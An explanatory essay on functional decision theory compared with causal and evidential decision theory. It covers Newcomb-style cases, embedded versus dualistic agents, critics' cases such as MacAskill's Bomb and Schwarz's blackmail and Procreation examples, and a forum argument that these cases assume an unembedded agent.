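# Functional decision theory and the claim that it contradicts itself when the agent is unembedded

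## What functional decision theory says, and what an embedded agent is

According to functional decision theory (FDT), a rational agent should treat her decision as the output of the mathematical function her reasoning computes, and choose the output that leads to the best outcome, counting everything in the world that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares, working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory behind safe AI, proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would lead her to expect the best outcome if she learned she had performed it. Levinstein and Soares later presented FDT in the *Journal of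 Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability if she acts in a certain way. They differ on what "its probability if she acts in a certain way" means. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) explains the difference through the hypothetical worlds that the agent imagines. She starts from her picture of the actual world, adds the act she is considering, changes whatever else she thinks must change with it, and works out what would happen. An EDT agent changes a great deal, a CDT agent changes as little as possible, and an FDT agent is somewhere in between. The theories agree on most everyday choices, because the only facts correlated with the act are the ones it causes. They differ when something else in the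 world is also correlated with the agent's choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts of such choices were 99 per cent accurate has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B.

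Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets conditions that most people in the debate would accept. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, and the agent has ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes. Neal adds that fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent taking one.

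A CDT agent takes both boxes. Her choice can't affect what the predictor did earlier, so her probability p that box B is full is the same whichever way she chooses. Taking only box B is therefore worth p × $1,000,000 in expectation, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning and leave box B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000.

An EDT agent treats her own act as evidence about the contents of box B. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it and box B is probably full; if she takes both, it is probably empty. Her sums are:

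- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000.

So she takes one box. The predictor need not be anything like this good, by the way. At these stakes any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough to make one box come out ahead on EDT's sums, and Neal uses this fact to describe Newcomb cases that somebody could stage with present-day technology. (He thinks the right choice in those cases is to take both boxes.)

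An FDT agent arrives at the same two figures, $990,000 and $11,000, and also takes one box, but by different reasoning. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) advises choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". Newcomb's problem has essentially two instances, one in the agent's head and one in whatever the predictor used to forecast her, such as a mental model, some notes or a computer simulation. The agent assumes that her function returns the same output in her head and in an accurate model of it. When she imagines it returning "both boxes", she imagines the model returning that too and box B almost certainly being empty, with a 1 per cent chance that the model was wrong.

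None of this requires a signal to travel backwards in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their agent doesn't believe in one. They also explain why an FDT agent who knows she will take one box, and is therefore 99 per cent sure that box B is full, doesn't change her mind at the last moment to get the extra thousand. Changing her mind would also be an output of her function. To work out what it is worth, she has to imagine that function returning "both boxes", and in the world she then imagines, the predictor has most likely predicted this and left box B empty.

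### Which correlations count

EDT and FDT can give the same answer for the same sums, but they give different answers in the smoking lesion, a case from Brian Skyrms. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of the people who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

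Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians would call this confounding. EDT recommends not smoking because the average utility of those who in fact smoke is terrible. CDT uses the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made everybody smoke, and it recommends smoking because smoking harms nobody. FDT agrees with CDT here because the lesion does not contain a model of the agent's reasoning, and her chance of having it stays the same whichever output her function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares call the example badly confused, since it works only if the agent is ignorant of her own desires, and they would like philosophers to stop using it. The example still shows which correlations FDT ignores.

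Yudkowsky and Soares call the correlations that FDT takes into account subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent when both would differ if the output of the same function differed, whether or not either event causes the other. In their example, two accurate calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on what the sum comes to. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows, her note depends causally on the display and subjunctively on the sum, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. That correlation is merely statistical, and FDT agents ignore it as they ignore the lesion.

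What a function returns on a given input is a matter of mathematics. If the agent's function f, given her situation x, returns "one box", then it could not have returned "both boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled 3159. Yet FDT requires her to compare her options by asking what would happen if f(x) were "both boxes". A conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of counterpossibles exists and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They respond that people manage to reason this way without such an account, as mathematicians comfortably do when they consider what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false.

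### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write their theory as a close relative of CDT. For CDT they use a formula built on the work of Judea Pearl, who devised a graphical calculus of causation:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and for FDT:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The symbols mean the following.

- x is what the agent has observed.
- a stands for any one of the actions open to her, and "argmax over a" returns the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible.
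- P is her probability distribution, in other words her beliefs. For an FDT agent it covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as ordinary facts. One of its variables might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all the probability on 7336.
- G is a graph: a set of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. In CDT's graph every arrow is causal. FDT's graph also has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence.
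- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under P, on the supposition that follows the bar.
- do(Z = z) is Pearl's operator. It sets the variable Z to the value z, recalculates everything that lies downstream of Z along the arrows, and leaves the rest alone.
- Act and Obs, in the CDT formula, are the variables for the agent's physical act and for her observation.
- FDT(P, G, x), where it appears inside the brackets of do, is the name of a variable in the agent's own model. It stands for whatever FDT returns on those inputs. (Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters there to mark the difference.) The formula thus refers to itself, which they regard as harmless.

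In Newcomb's problem, the agent sets this variable first to "one box" and then to "both boxes". One arrow runs from the variable to her act, another runs from it to the prediction, and a third runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. Changing the setting therefore changes both what she takes and what she probably finds. In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow runs from the variable to her act, but none runs to the cancer.

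FDT takes the graph G as an input rather than deriving it, and nobody yet has a general account of how to find the right graph. Without the arrow from the function to the prediction, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility under the same formula, as it does under CDT. So FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem requires both the formula and the claim that a good prediction depends on the function it predicts.

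### When the agent can see into both boxes

The formulas also differ in how they treat observations. CDT's formula contains the term "Obs = x", so the agent conditions on what she sees and excludes possibilities that conflict with it. FDT's formula has no such term, and the observation x appears only in the name of the variable on which she intervenes. When an FDT agent sees something new, she keeps weighing the same possibilities but intervenes on a different variable in the graph.

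The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, illustrates this. It differs from Newcomb's problem only in that box B is transparent too. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Whether the predictor can be reliable depends on what she forecasts. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a version in which she forecasts whether the agent will take one box. An agent could then adopt the rule "take one box exactly when the million is missing". If the predictor forecasts one box, the agent sees a million and takes both; if she forecasts both, the agent sees an empty box and takes only that. Both forecasts are wrong, so a reliable predictor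 is impossible. In Drescher's version, the predictor forecasts only the agent's response to a full box, so this problem does not arise.

Under CDT and EDT, the agent should take both boxes. She can see the million, so she is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and her choice no longer gives her any evidence about box B.

The FDT agent intervenes on the variable for her function's output when she sees a full box. A separate variable represents the output when she sees an empty one. We write q for her probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty.

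If her function returns "one box" on seeing a full box, then with probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this, box B is full, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves box B empty. The other variable then determines what she does, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + q × $10.

If it returns "both boxes", there is a 0.01 probability that the predictor has erred, box B is full, and she gets $1,001,000, which contributes $10,010 to the expectation (the paper misprints this figure as "$110,00"). There is a 0.99 probability that the predictor is right and box B is empty, which contributes another q × $990.

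Anyone who finds box B empty does better by taking the thousand dollars, so q should be 1. The expected payoff is then $990,010 for taking only box B when it is full and $11,000 for taking both boxes, so the FDT agent leaves a thousand dollars that she can see.

The calculation behind the $11,000 assigns 99 per cent of the probability to situations where the agent sees an empty box, although she is looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. If choosing well means imagining a universe in which the box is empty while she can plainly see that it is full, they write, "then so be it". Their reason is that agents disposed to take one box nearly always see a full box B, while agents disposed to take both hardly ever do. But that shows which disposition pays before anybody has looked into the boxes, and this agent has already looked.

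### Alexei and Emmy

In FDT's calculations, the agent makes the choice and is also a part of the world that other parts can model. Most formal theories of choice leave out the second role. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain this omission in *Embedded Agency*.

Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. To him, the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels, and his task is to find the presses that score best. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his mind. Because he is outside the game, he never has to think about himself, and he can treat himself as an indivisible atom that nothing in the game can alter.

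Demski and Garrabrant write that "Alexei can poke the universe and see what happens," but Emmy is part of the universe she is trying to affect. She has no function to feed with inputs, only an environment that contains her, and her choice is a fact about that environment. Since she will take only one action, it is not clear what it means for her to pick an action that is better than the others.

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents: they have no well-defined channels for input and output, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. An agent that is unembedded in the structural sense, like Alexei, is not part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and other writers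 call them "decoupled".

Their main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent learner. AIXI assigns probabilities to every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, just as nothing in a video game can rewire the player.

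The dispute over FDT uses "unembedded" in a structural sense, for an agent who stands outside her world, and also in an epistemic sense, for an agent who knows from outside what her world contains. Alexei is unembedded in both senses, since he stands outside the game and knows what is in it. But an agent can be outside its environment without having that knowledge, as AIXI is, because it does not know which environment it has.

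Everitt and colleagues make the structural distinction more precise. In their dualistic model, an agent can influence its surroundings only by acting, and those surroundings hold no information about it beyond what it has done. This is accurate for a chess program. Expected utility is then straightforward to calculate, because each action a has a single probability distribution over what the agent will perceive next. The embedded model adds a hidden state s, such as the contents of the opaque box, which can influence both the action and its consequences. The agent now has to decide whether considering an action should change its beliefs about s. EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the action, while CDT uses P(s). Everitt and colleagues conclude that Newcomb's problem can't be properly stated in the dualistic model, because that model requires one distribution per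 action, and EDT and CDT disagree about which distribution to use.

Demski and Garrabrant reach much the same conclusion without formal notation. Emmy, their embedded agent, is smaller than her world, so the world can contain copies of her and good models of her. She faces Newcomb-like problems when several parts of the world are roughly like her. They add that whoever writes down a decision problem does so from outside. The writer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can try different agents in the same position. Emmy cannot do that from inside the world.

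Being embedded does not by itself mean that an agent must follow FDT. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a mathematical theory of agents who hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent herself, and who predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents are fully embedded, and they reason by EDT.

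### How much of the agent each graph contains

All three theories can use a graph that includes the agent's character. In Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of Newcomb's problem, the graphs for the EDT and CDT agents each include a variable for the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, and the prediction depends on it. The theories differ in how they treat that part of the graph.

MacDermott and colleagues make the comparison clearer by using separate variables for the agent's decision and the decision rule that produces it. The prediction depends on the rule. An EDT agent conditions on her decision, which is evidence about her rule, and therefore about the prediction and the contents of box B. A CDT agent intervenes on her decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the rule or the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on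 the rule, which affects both the decision and the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues say that to measure the quantity CDT needs, an experimenter would have to assign actions to agents at random "as an outsider to the system", because otherwise the predictor could foresee the assignments. A CDT agent may well know that she is a physical thing with a predictable character, but when she weighs her options, she treats her act as if it came from a player with a controller, like Alexei.

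The prisoner's dilemma against a twin shows why FDT needs its logical arrows too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. In a purely physical graph, changing the agent's rule doesn't change the twin's. In FDT's graph the two rules are one function, so changing it changes what both players do, and the agent cooperates. FDT doesn't need logical arrows to get its answer in the transparent Newcomb problem, since, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a version of CDT that chose a rule without conditioning on what the agent saw would also leave the thousand dollars behind.

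| Theory | What the agent varies | What she does with an observation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, box B full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her act, as evidence | Conditions on it | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Her act, as an outside intervention | Conditions on it | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| FDT | The output of her decision function | Switches to another variable | One box | One box | Cooperates |

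MacDermott and colleagues simplify FDT slightly by treating it as choosing a policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. The published formula chooses only the output for the observation the agent has actually made. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer the policy version and that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

In Alexei's graph, the decision function has a single arrow, to his own act, because nothing else in the game computes or models what he computes. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three formulas return the same answer when every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects, so FDT recommends the same act to Alexei as the other two. Its recommendation differs only when something besides the agent's act depends directly on the agent's decision function, as the predictor's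 model does.

In July 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FDT only applies to embedded agents*, used this connection to defend FDT. Critics of FDT describe cases in which it recommends a certain and terrible loss. The post replies that these cases assume an agent who knows from outside what her world contains, and that FDT contradicts itself for such an agent, so the cases don't count against FDT for embedded agents. Is there really a contradiction, and if so, how many of the objections to FDT does it answer?

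## The critics' cases: choosing a certain loss

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the FDT agent gives up a thousand dollars but gets a million. Critics of FDT have devised cases in which following it looks far worse. The best known comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) to help explain why FDT has many admirers on forums like LessWrong but few among academic decision theorists.

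### Bomb

MacAskill calls his case Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by simulating her. The predictor put a bomb in the Left box if the forecast was Right, and put nothing in it if the forecast was Left. Only one in a trillion trillion of these forecasts is wrong. In a note, the predictor explained that the forecast was Right and that Left therefore contains a bomb.

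The agent is the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another choice that somebody has predicted.

Most of these details rule out reasons for taking Left that a CDT agent could also accept. The agent can't be building a reputation for firmness, because nobody else is alive, or training herself for the next prediction, because there won't be one. Her life is happy, so she has no wish to end it. Left's only advantage is $100, which she has nowhere to spend.

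CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. Under either theory she conditions on what she sees, so she compares a horrible death with a small fee. FDT recommends taking Left.

1. The agent sees a bomb and a note, so she intervenes on the variable for what her decision function returns on seeing them. An empty Left box stays among the possibilities she weighs.
2. She supposes that it returns "Right". The simulation ran the same function, so it also chose Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and the agent pays $100.
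3. She supposes that it returns "Left". Then the simulation also chose Left, the predictor left the box empty, and she takes it for nothing.
4. A small risk remains. If her function returns "Left", there is one chance in a trillion trillion that the predictor gets her wrong and she takes a box with a bomb in it. At those odds, saving $100 is worth the risk unless she thinks burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

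So she takes Left, and the bomb goes off. MacAskill says she does this "in the full knowledge" of what will happen to her.

The reasoning is the same as in the transparent Newcomb problem, but the agent's position is different. In that problem, an agent who takes one box sees that it is full, as she should expect if the predictor is reliable. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left sees a bomb in it, and her choice proves that the predictor has made a once-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Yet she chooses Left because such predictions are almost always right.

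### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill draws a general principle from the case, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what utility each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks this should constrain any plausible decision theory, because nobody needs expected utility theory to choose when nothing is uncertain.

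To bring Bomb under the principle, he also stipulates that the agent is certain of the outcome of each act. She will burn to death if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right. Under Guaranteed Payoffs she should take Right, but under FDT she should still take Left.

Guaranteed Payoffs is a weak principle. It does not apply to Newcomb's problem, where the agent doesn't know what is in box B. CDT and EDT both satisfy it, since an agent who is already certain of the state of the world learns nothing about it from her own act. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because she accepts EDT can therefore keep Guaranteed Payoffs and reject FDT. The FDT agent already violates the principle in the transparent Newcomb problem, but there she loses a thousand dollars, whereas in Bomb she loses her life.

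MacAskill also argues that FDT does badly by its proponents' own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares want to judge decision theories by how much utility they achieve, and he says he agrees with the spirit of that. But in Bomb, the followers of CDT and EDT lose $100 and the follower of FDT loses everything. FDT's defenders reply that the score should be each policy's expected value before the predictor fills the boxes. MacAskill thinks that a great deal of work might repair some of the theory's other faults, but that every form of FDT will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

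He anticipates the objection that a good reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. He replies that this depends on what counts as evidence, because an agent gives probability 1 to whatever is part of her evidence. He also replies that a very similar principle would cover agents who are almost certain. The second answer seems right, because an agent who was only 99 per cent sure that the bomb was real would still be accepting a 99 per cent chance of death for the sake of $100 if she took Left.

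One commenter under MacAskill's essay suspected that Bomb is persuasive because its outcome is horrific. The commenter said most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, so their reaction to Bomb may come from a general difficulty with tiny probabilities. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. That makes FDT's answer easier to accept, but it still conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs, since the agent would be choosing a certain loss of $1,000 over a certain loss of $100.

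### What did the simulated chooser see?

The predictor ran a simulation of the agent, but MacAskill's description doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, and FDT can't be applied without that fact. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, called the example "a bit underdefined" in another comment under the essay, because the predictor both forecasts the choice and tells the agent the forecast.

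Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box and no note. She would take Left, since it was free and harmless. The predictor should then have left the box empty, so a bomb in it means that something went wrong. FDT now recommends that the real agent take Right. She intervenes on the variable for what her function returns when she sees a bomb, but the forecast depends on a different variable, the one for what it returns when she sees none, so her decision doesn't affect the forecast. All three theories then recommend paying the $100, which leaves the critics with no objection to FDT in this version.

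Now suppose the simulated agent saw a bomb and the same note. The forecast then depends on the same variable that the real agent intervenes on, and the four steps above hold. MacAskill's argument requires this version, although he does not specify it.

Saying that the predictor simulates the agent in whatever situation she will really face would not help either, because that is circular, as another commenter under the essay noticed. The agent's choice may depend on whether she sees a bomb. Whether she sees one depends on the forecast, which is supposed to be a forecast of her choice.

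A reader's comment on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of FDT, describes a further difficulty caused by the note. The agent might find no note, a note forecasting Left or a note forecasting Right, and she could take either box in each case, so there are eight possible decision functions. There would be only two if notes were impossible. One of the eight takes whichever box the note does not name. If the predictor always leaves a truthful note, every forecast about such an agent is wrong, and a contrarian agent can defeat the predictor in a similar way in some versions of the transparent Newcomb problem. The commenter keeps the tiny error rate and infers that truthful notes must be extremely rare. On those assumptions, under FDT, an agent who finds a note forecasting Right should take Right and pay.

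### Bomb*

A rewritten case, Bomb*, removes these difficulties. It appeared in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post by an FDT supporter who finds MacAskill's wording confusing. The predictor is now called Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a nearly perfect predictor. Omega is long dead, and the agent is again the last person in the universe. She has a happy life ahead of her and will face no more predictions.

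Both boxes are transparent, and the agent can see a live bomb in Left. Right holds a glitter bomb, which will cover her and her living room in glitter that takes several hours to clean up. This makes more sense than a $100 charge, because she has no shops to spend money in. There is no note. Omega forecast what she would do "when faced with exactly this situation", meaning one in which she sees a bomb in Left. Omega put a bomb in Left if it forecast that she would take Right, and put nothing in Left if it forecast that she would take Left. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, as before.

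The forecast concerns the agent's response to a visible bomb, so it depends on the variable she intervenes on, and FDT clearly recommends Left. The circularity also disappears, because Omega needs to forecast only how she would respond to seeing a bomb. An agent who would take Right finds a bomb and takes Right, as Omega forecast. If she would take Left, she almost always finds an empty box, and the forecast is never tested. The failure rate therefore has to cover everyone Omega assesses, since Omega is wrong about every agent who sees the bomb and takes Left.

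Bomb* does not mention a simulation either, and its author considers one unnecessary. That fits FDT's formula, which requires only that the forecast depend on the agent's decision function. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* had made the same point about the original case. If the predictor analysed the agent's brain carefully without simulating her, FDT would still seem to recommend Left, but she would have no particular reason to suspect that she was a simulated copy.

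Supporters of FDT disagree about this. Armstrong thought that an agent should go right if she knew what the forecast was and the predictor had not simulated her. Others want to keep the possibility of simulation, because an agent who may be a simulation may have nothing to fear from the bomb. A reader offered that defence in response to the post that introduced Bomb*. The post's author called the defence a good way to build intuition, but said that FDT's supporters still have to explain what an agent who really is in the situation should do, and why.

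### The leg and the blackmailer

Bomb and Bomb* describe situations that an FDT agent almost never faces. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), that rarity is irrelevant because the bomb is in the box and the agent knows it. The post also gives a case in which the loss is not rare.

Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent and guesses whether, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. His guesses are 99.9 per cent accurate, and he wakes her only if he guesses that she will do it. Waking is very good for her. She wakes, and thirty years later she has to decide whether to cut off her leg.

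Let W be the value the agent places on waking and C the value she places on keeping her leg, with endless sleep counted as zero. If her function returns "cut", she wakes with probability 0.999 and later loses the leg, for an expected value of 0.999 × (W − C). If it returns "don't cut", she wakes only when the predictor errs, for an expected value of 0.001 × W. Cutting has the higher expected value whenever W is more than about 1.001 times C, so an FDT agent should cut if she values waking even slightly more than her leg.

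FDT agents usually suffer the loss in this case, so a defender of FDT cannot argue that it is rare. Of every thousand agents who would cut, 999 wake up and eventually do so. The defender can argue that they get something in return, as the agent in the transparent Newcomb problem got her million, because people who would refuse to cut almost never wake. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the agent is already awake, so the probability of waking is 100 per cent and amputation cannot raise it.

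Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, gives a more everyday example in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and he later published much of his report, along with his reasons for thinking the theory wrong. In his example, a blackmailer can ruin the agent by revealing an indiscretion, and the agent can prevent this by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people respond, though not infallible, and the agent is certain never to be in such a position again. Under FDT, the agent should refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

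Schwarz calls recommendations like this one "insane", but he admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. The same is true of Bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs generalises the judgement against taking Left, so anyone willing to take Left will reject the principle too.

### Procreation

Schwarz's other case, Procreation, has neither a predictor nor a simulation. A man deciding whether to have children is certain that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He greatly values existing, even miserably.

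If FDT recommended against having children, the man's father would probably have had none, and there is a significant chance that the man would not exist. If FDT recommended having them, his father would have followed that advice too. The man prefers a miserable life to not existing, so FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his place would reason that he exists whatever he now does, so he would have no children and live happily.

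The father has not modelled his son or tried to forecast anything about him. The two choices are connected only because father and son follow the same theory in the same situation, like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. (Whether their situations are similar enough for that is a question about when two people compute the same function.)

The case also rules out a defence that works quite well for Bomb*. An engineer designing an agent for Omega to assess would have good reason to build one that takes Left, since the design would affect Omega's forecast and the agent would almost certainly find the box empty. But no engineer could have such a reason to make the son procreate, because by the time there is a son to design, the father has already chosen. Schwarz concludes that FDT counts both the consequences of an agent's own dispositions and what other people would have done if the theory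 had given different advice.

A reader objected that the story could not happen if each generation's choice is certain to match the next one's. Each father in the line had children because his own existence depended on his father having reasoned the same way. But the line must have begun with somebody who had no such father. Having children would have made him miserable and gained him nothing, so he would have had none, and his descendants would not exist. Schwarz replied that he never meant the connection to be certain in any of his cases. He added that in Procreation he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better than CDT agents. FDT counts the man's own existence as a benefit of his choice, but he must already exist to make it.

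### What each case stipulates

*FDT only applies to embedded agents* replies to Bomb*, and to anyone who adds to such a case that the agent knows she is not in a simulation. Which of the critics' cases it answers therefore depends on what each case stipulates, and on which stipulations the critics added later. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, knows that he is not the simulated algorithm because he is conscious and, by stipulation, it is not. Schwarz wrote in a later discussion of the blackmail case that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

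| Case | Predictor | Simulation | Certainty about the payoffs | Certainty of being the real chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Yes; wrong once in a trillion trillion | Yes | Yes, when MacAskill applies Guaranteed Payoffs | Not stated, but implied if she has no uncertainty about her situation |
| Bomb* | Yes; wrong once in a trillion trillion | None mentioned | Yes; she can see the bomb | Not stated |
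| The leg | Yes; right 99.9 per cent of the time | Yes | Yes; she is already awake | Yes, given the added stipulation that the simulation is not conscious |
| Blackmail | Yes; the blackmailer, who is extremely reliable | None mentioned | Yes; $1 or ruin | Added by Schwarz in a later comment |
| Procreation | No | No | Yes; having children means misery | Not stated, but nobody has simulated him |

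## The reply that these cases describe an unembedded agent

Elias Schmied introduced Bomb* on 8 July 2026, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He tried to make FDT's advice easier to accept without arguing that burning to death is rational. He asked his readers to commit immediately to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. He observed that someone who had really made this commitment would take Left.

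*FDT only applies to embedded agents* argues that this concedes too much. (It calls Schmied's piece "a post from yesterday", which dates the reply to 9 July.) It says that people who find FDT absurd presumably don't see themselves as embedded agents, and that a version of FDT made to suit them is incompatible with embeddedness. Its author doesn't blame them, since seeing oneself as embedded is hard, and admits to failing at it all the time. The same author commented under Schmied's post that critics like to ask what the agent should do if she really is in the situation, and that anyone who asks this has implicitly stopped treating her as embedded.

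### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that FDT is for agents who have good reason to think someone can predict them. Here, X is the agent and Y is the predictor.

1. X rationally believes that Y is very likely to predict her actions correctly.
2. Because the belief is rational, it must rest on a causal link between her actions and Y's predictions, and X must know of this link.
3. X acts after Y predicts, so her action doesn't cause the prediction. Something else must cause both. The author calls it X's "code".
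4. Y must be able to know this code, so it is part of Y's universe, which is also X's.
5. X is therefore an embedded agent.

The author says in a note that the causal link explains why Y can predict X, and that it has nothing to do with how X makes her decision. Without this explanation, talk of causes may look odd in a defence of FDT.

The rest of the argument deals with a stipulation that critics often add, that the agent knows she is not in a simulation.

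6. To know that her universe is not a simulation, X would have to know that it isn't part of anything bigger.
7. To know that, she would have to be "bigger" than the universe herself.
8. An embedded agent is not bigger than her universe. An embedded agent who knows that her universe is not a simulation is therefore a contradiction.

According to this argument, critics who add the stipulation are describing a self-contradictory "unembedded FDT", whose bizarre recommendations don't count against FDT itself.

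The author accepts that an unembedded agent can imagine a universe that is not a simulation, and can imagine acting on it as a player acts on a video game. The author seems to suggest that readers of Bomb* picture themselves as the player and mistake this for being in the room with the bomb.

The author also doesn't think that embedded agents must always be agnostic about simulations. Dreams and other familiar illusions usually have flaws that we notice. We have never heard of anyone who lived through a fifty-year illusion and then woke up at the moment before it began, as a character in a Hindu story does. So it isn't absurd for someone to be 99 per cent confident that she is not in a simulation, though the author doesn't defend the exact number. Her confidence should fall when she learns that Omega can predict her almost perfectly, because Omega may be simulating her. According to the author,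 nobody can then restore it by adding "but you know you are not in a simulation".

### The verdict on Bomb*

The author's embedded agent takes Left in Bomb*, but she doesn't expect to burn. The case rules out the explanations she would first think of in real life: that she has overrated Omega, that Omega is murdering her for fun, or that she has misunderstood something. The author concludes that the agent must be in a counterfactual simulation, such as a hallucination Omega has induced to see what she would do. The usual argument for Left, based on the value of the policy before Omega filled the boxes, still holds. She may even have a causal reason to take Left, since what she does in the simulation will affect what she finds when Omega sets up the real boxes.

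If she is right about that, CDT could also recommend Left, provided she cares about the person who will face the real boxes. This part of the defence therefore doesn't depend on FDT.

The elimination also leaves out the most ordinary explanation, which is that the agent is going to take Right and Omega forecast this correctly. She should then expect to see a bomb in Left. The bomb is puzzling only if she is sure that she will take Left. Even then, Omega may have made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. The author needs a reason to think a simulation is more likely than a mistake.

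The author credits Stuart Armstrong with a similar point. In his comment on MacAskill's essay, Armstrong imagined a predictor who simulates the agent to see whether she would go left after reading a forecast that she will go right. He thought she should go left because, given the probabilities in the case, "you are almost certainly a simulation". But he thought an agent whom nobody had simulated should go right.

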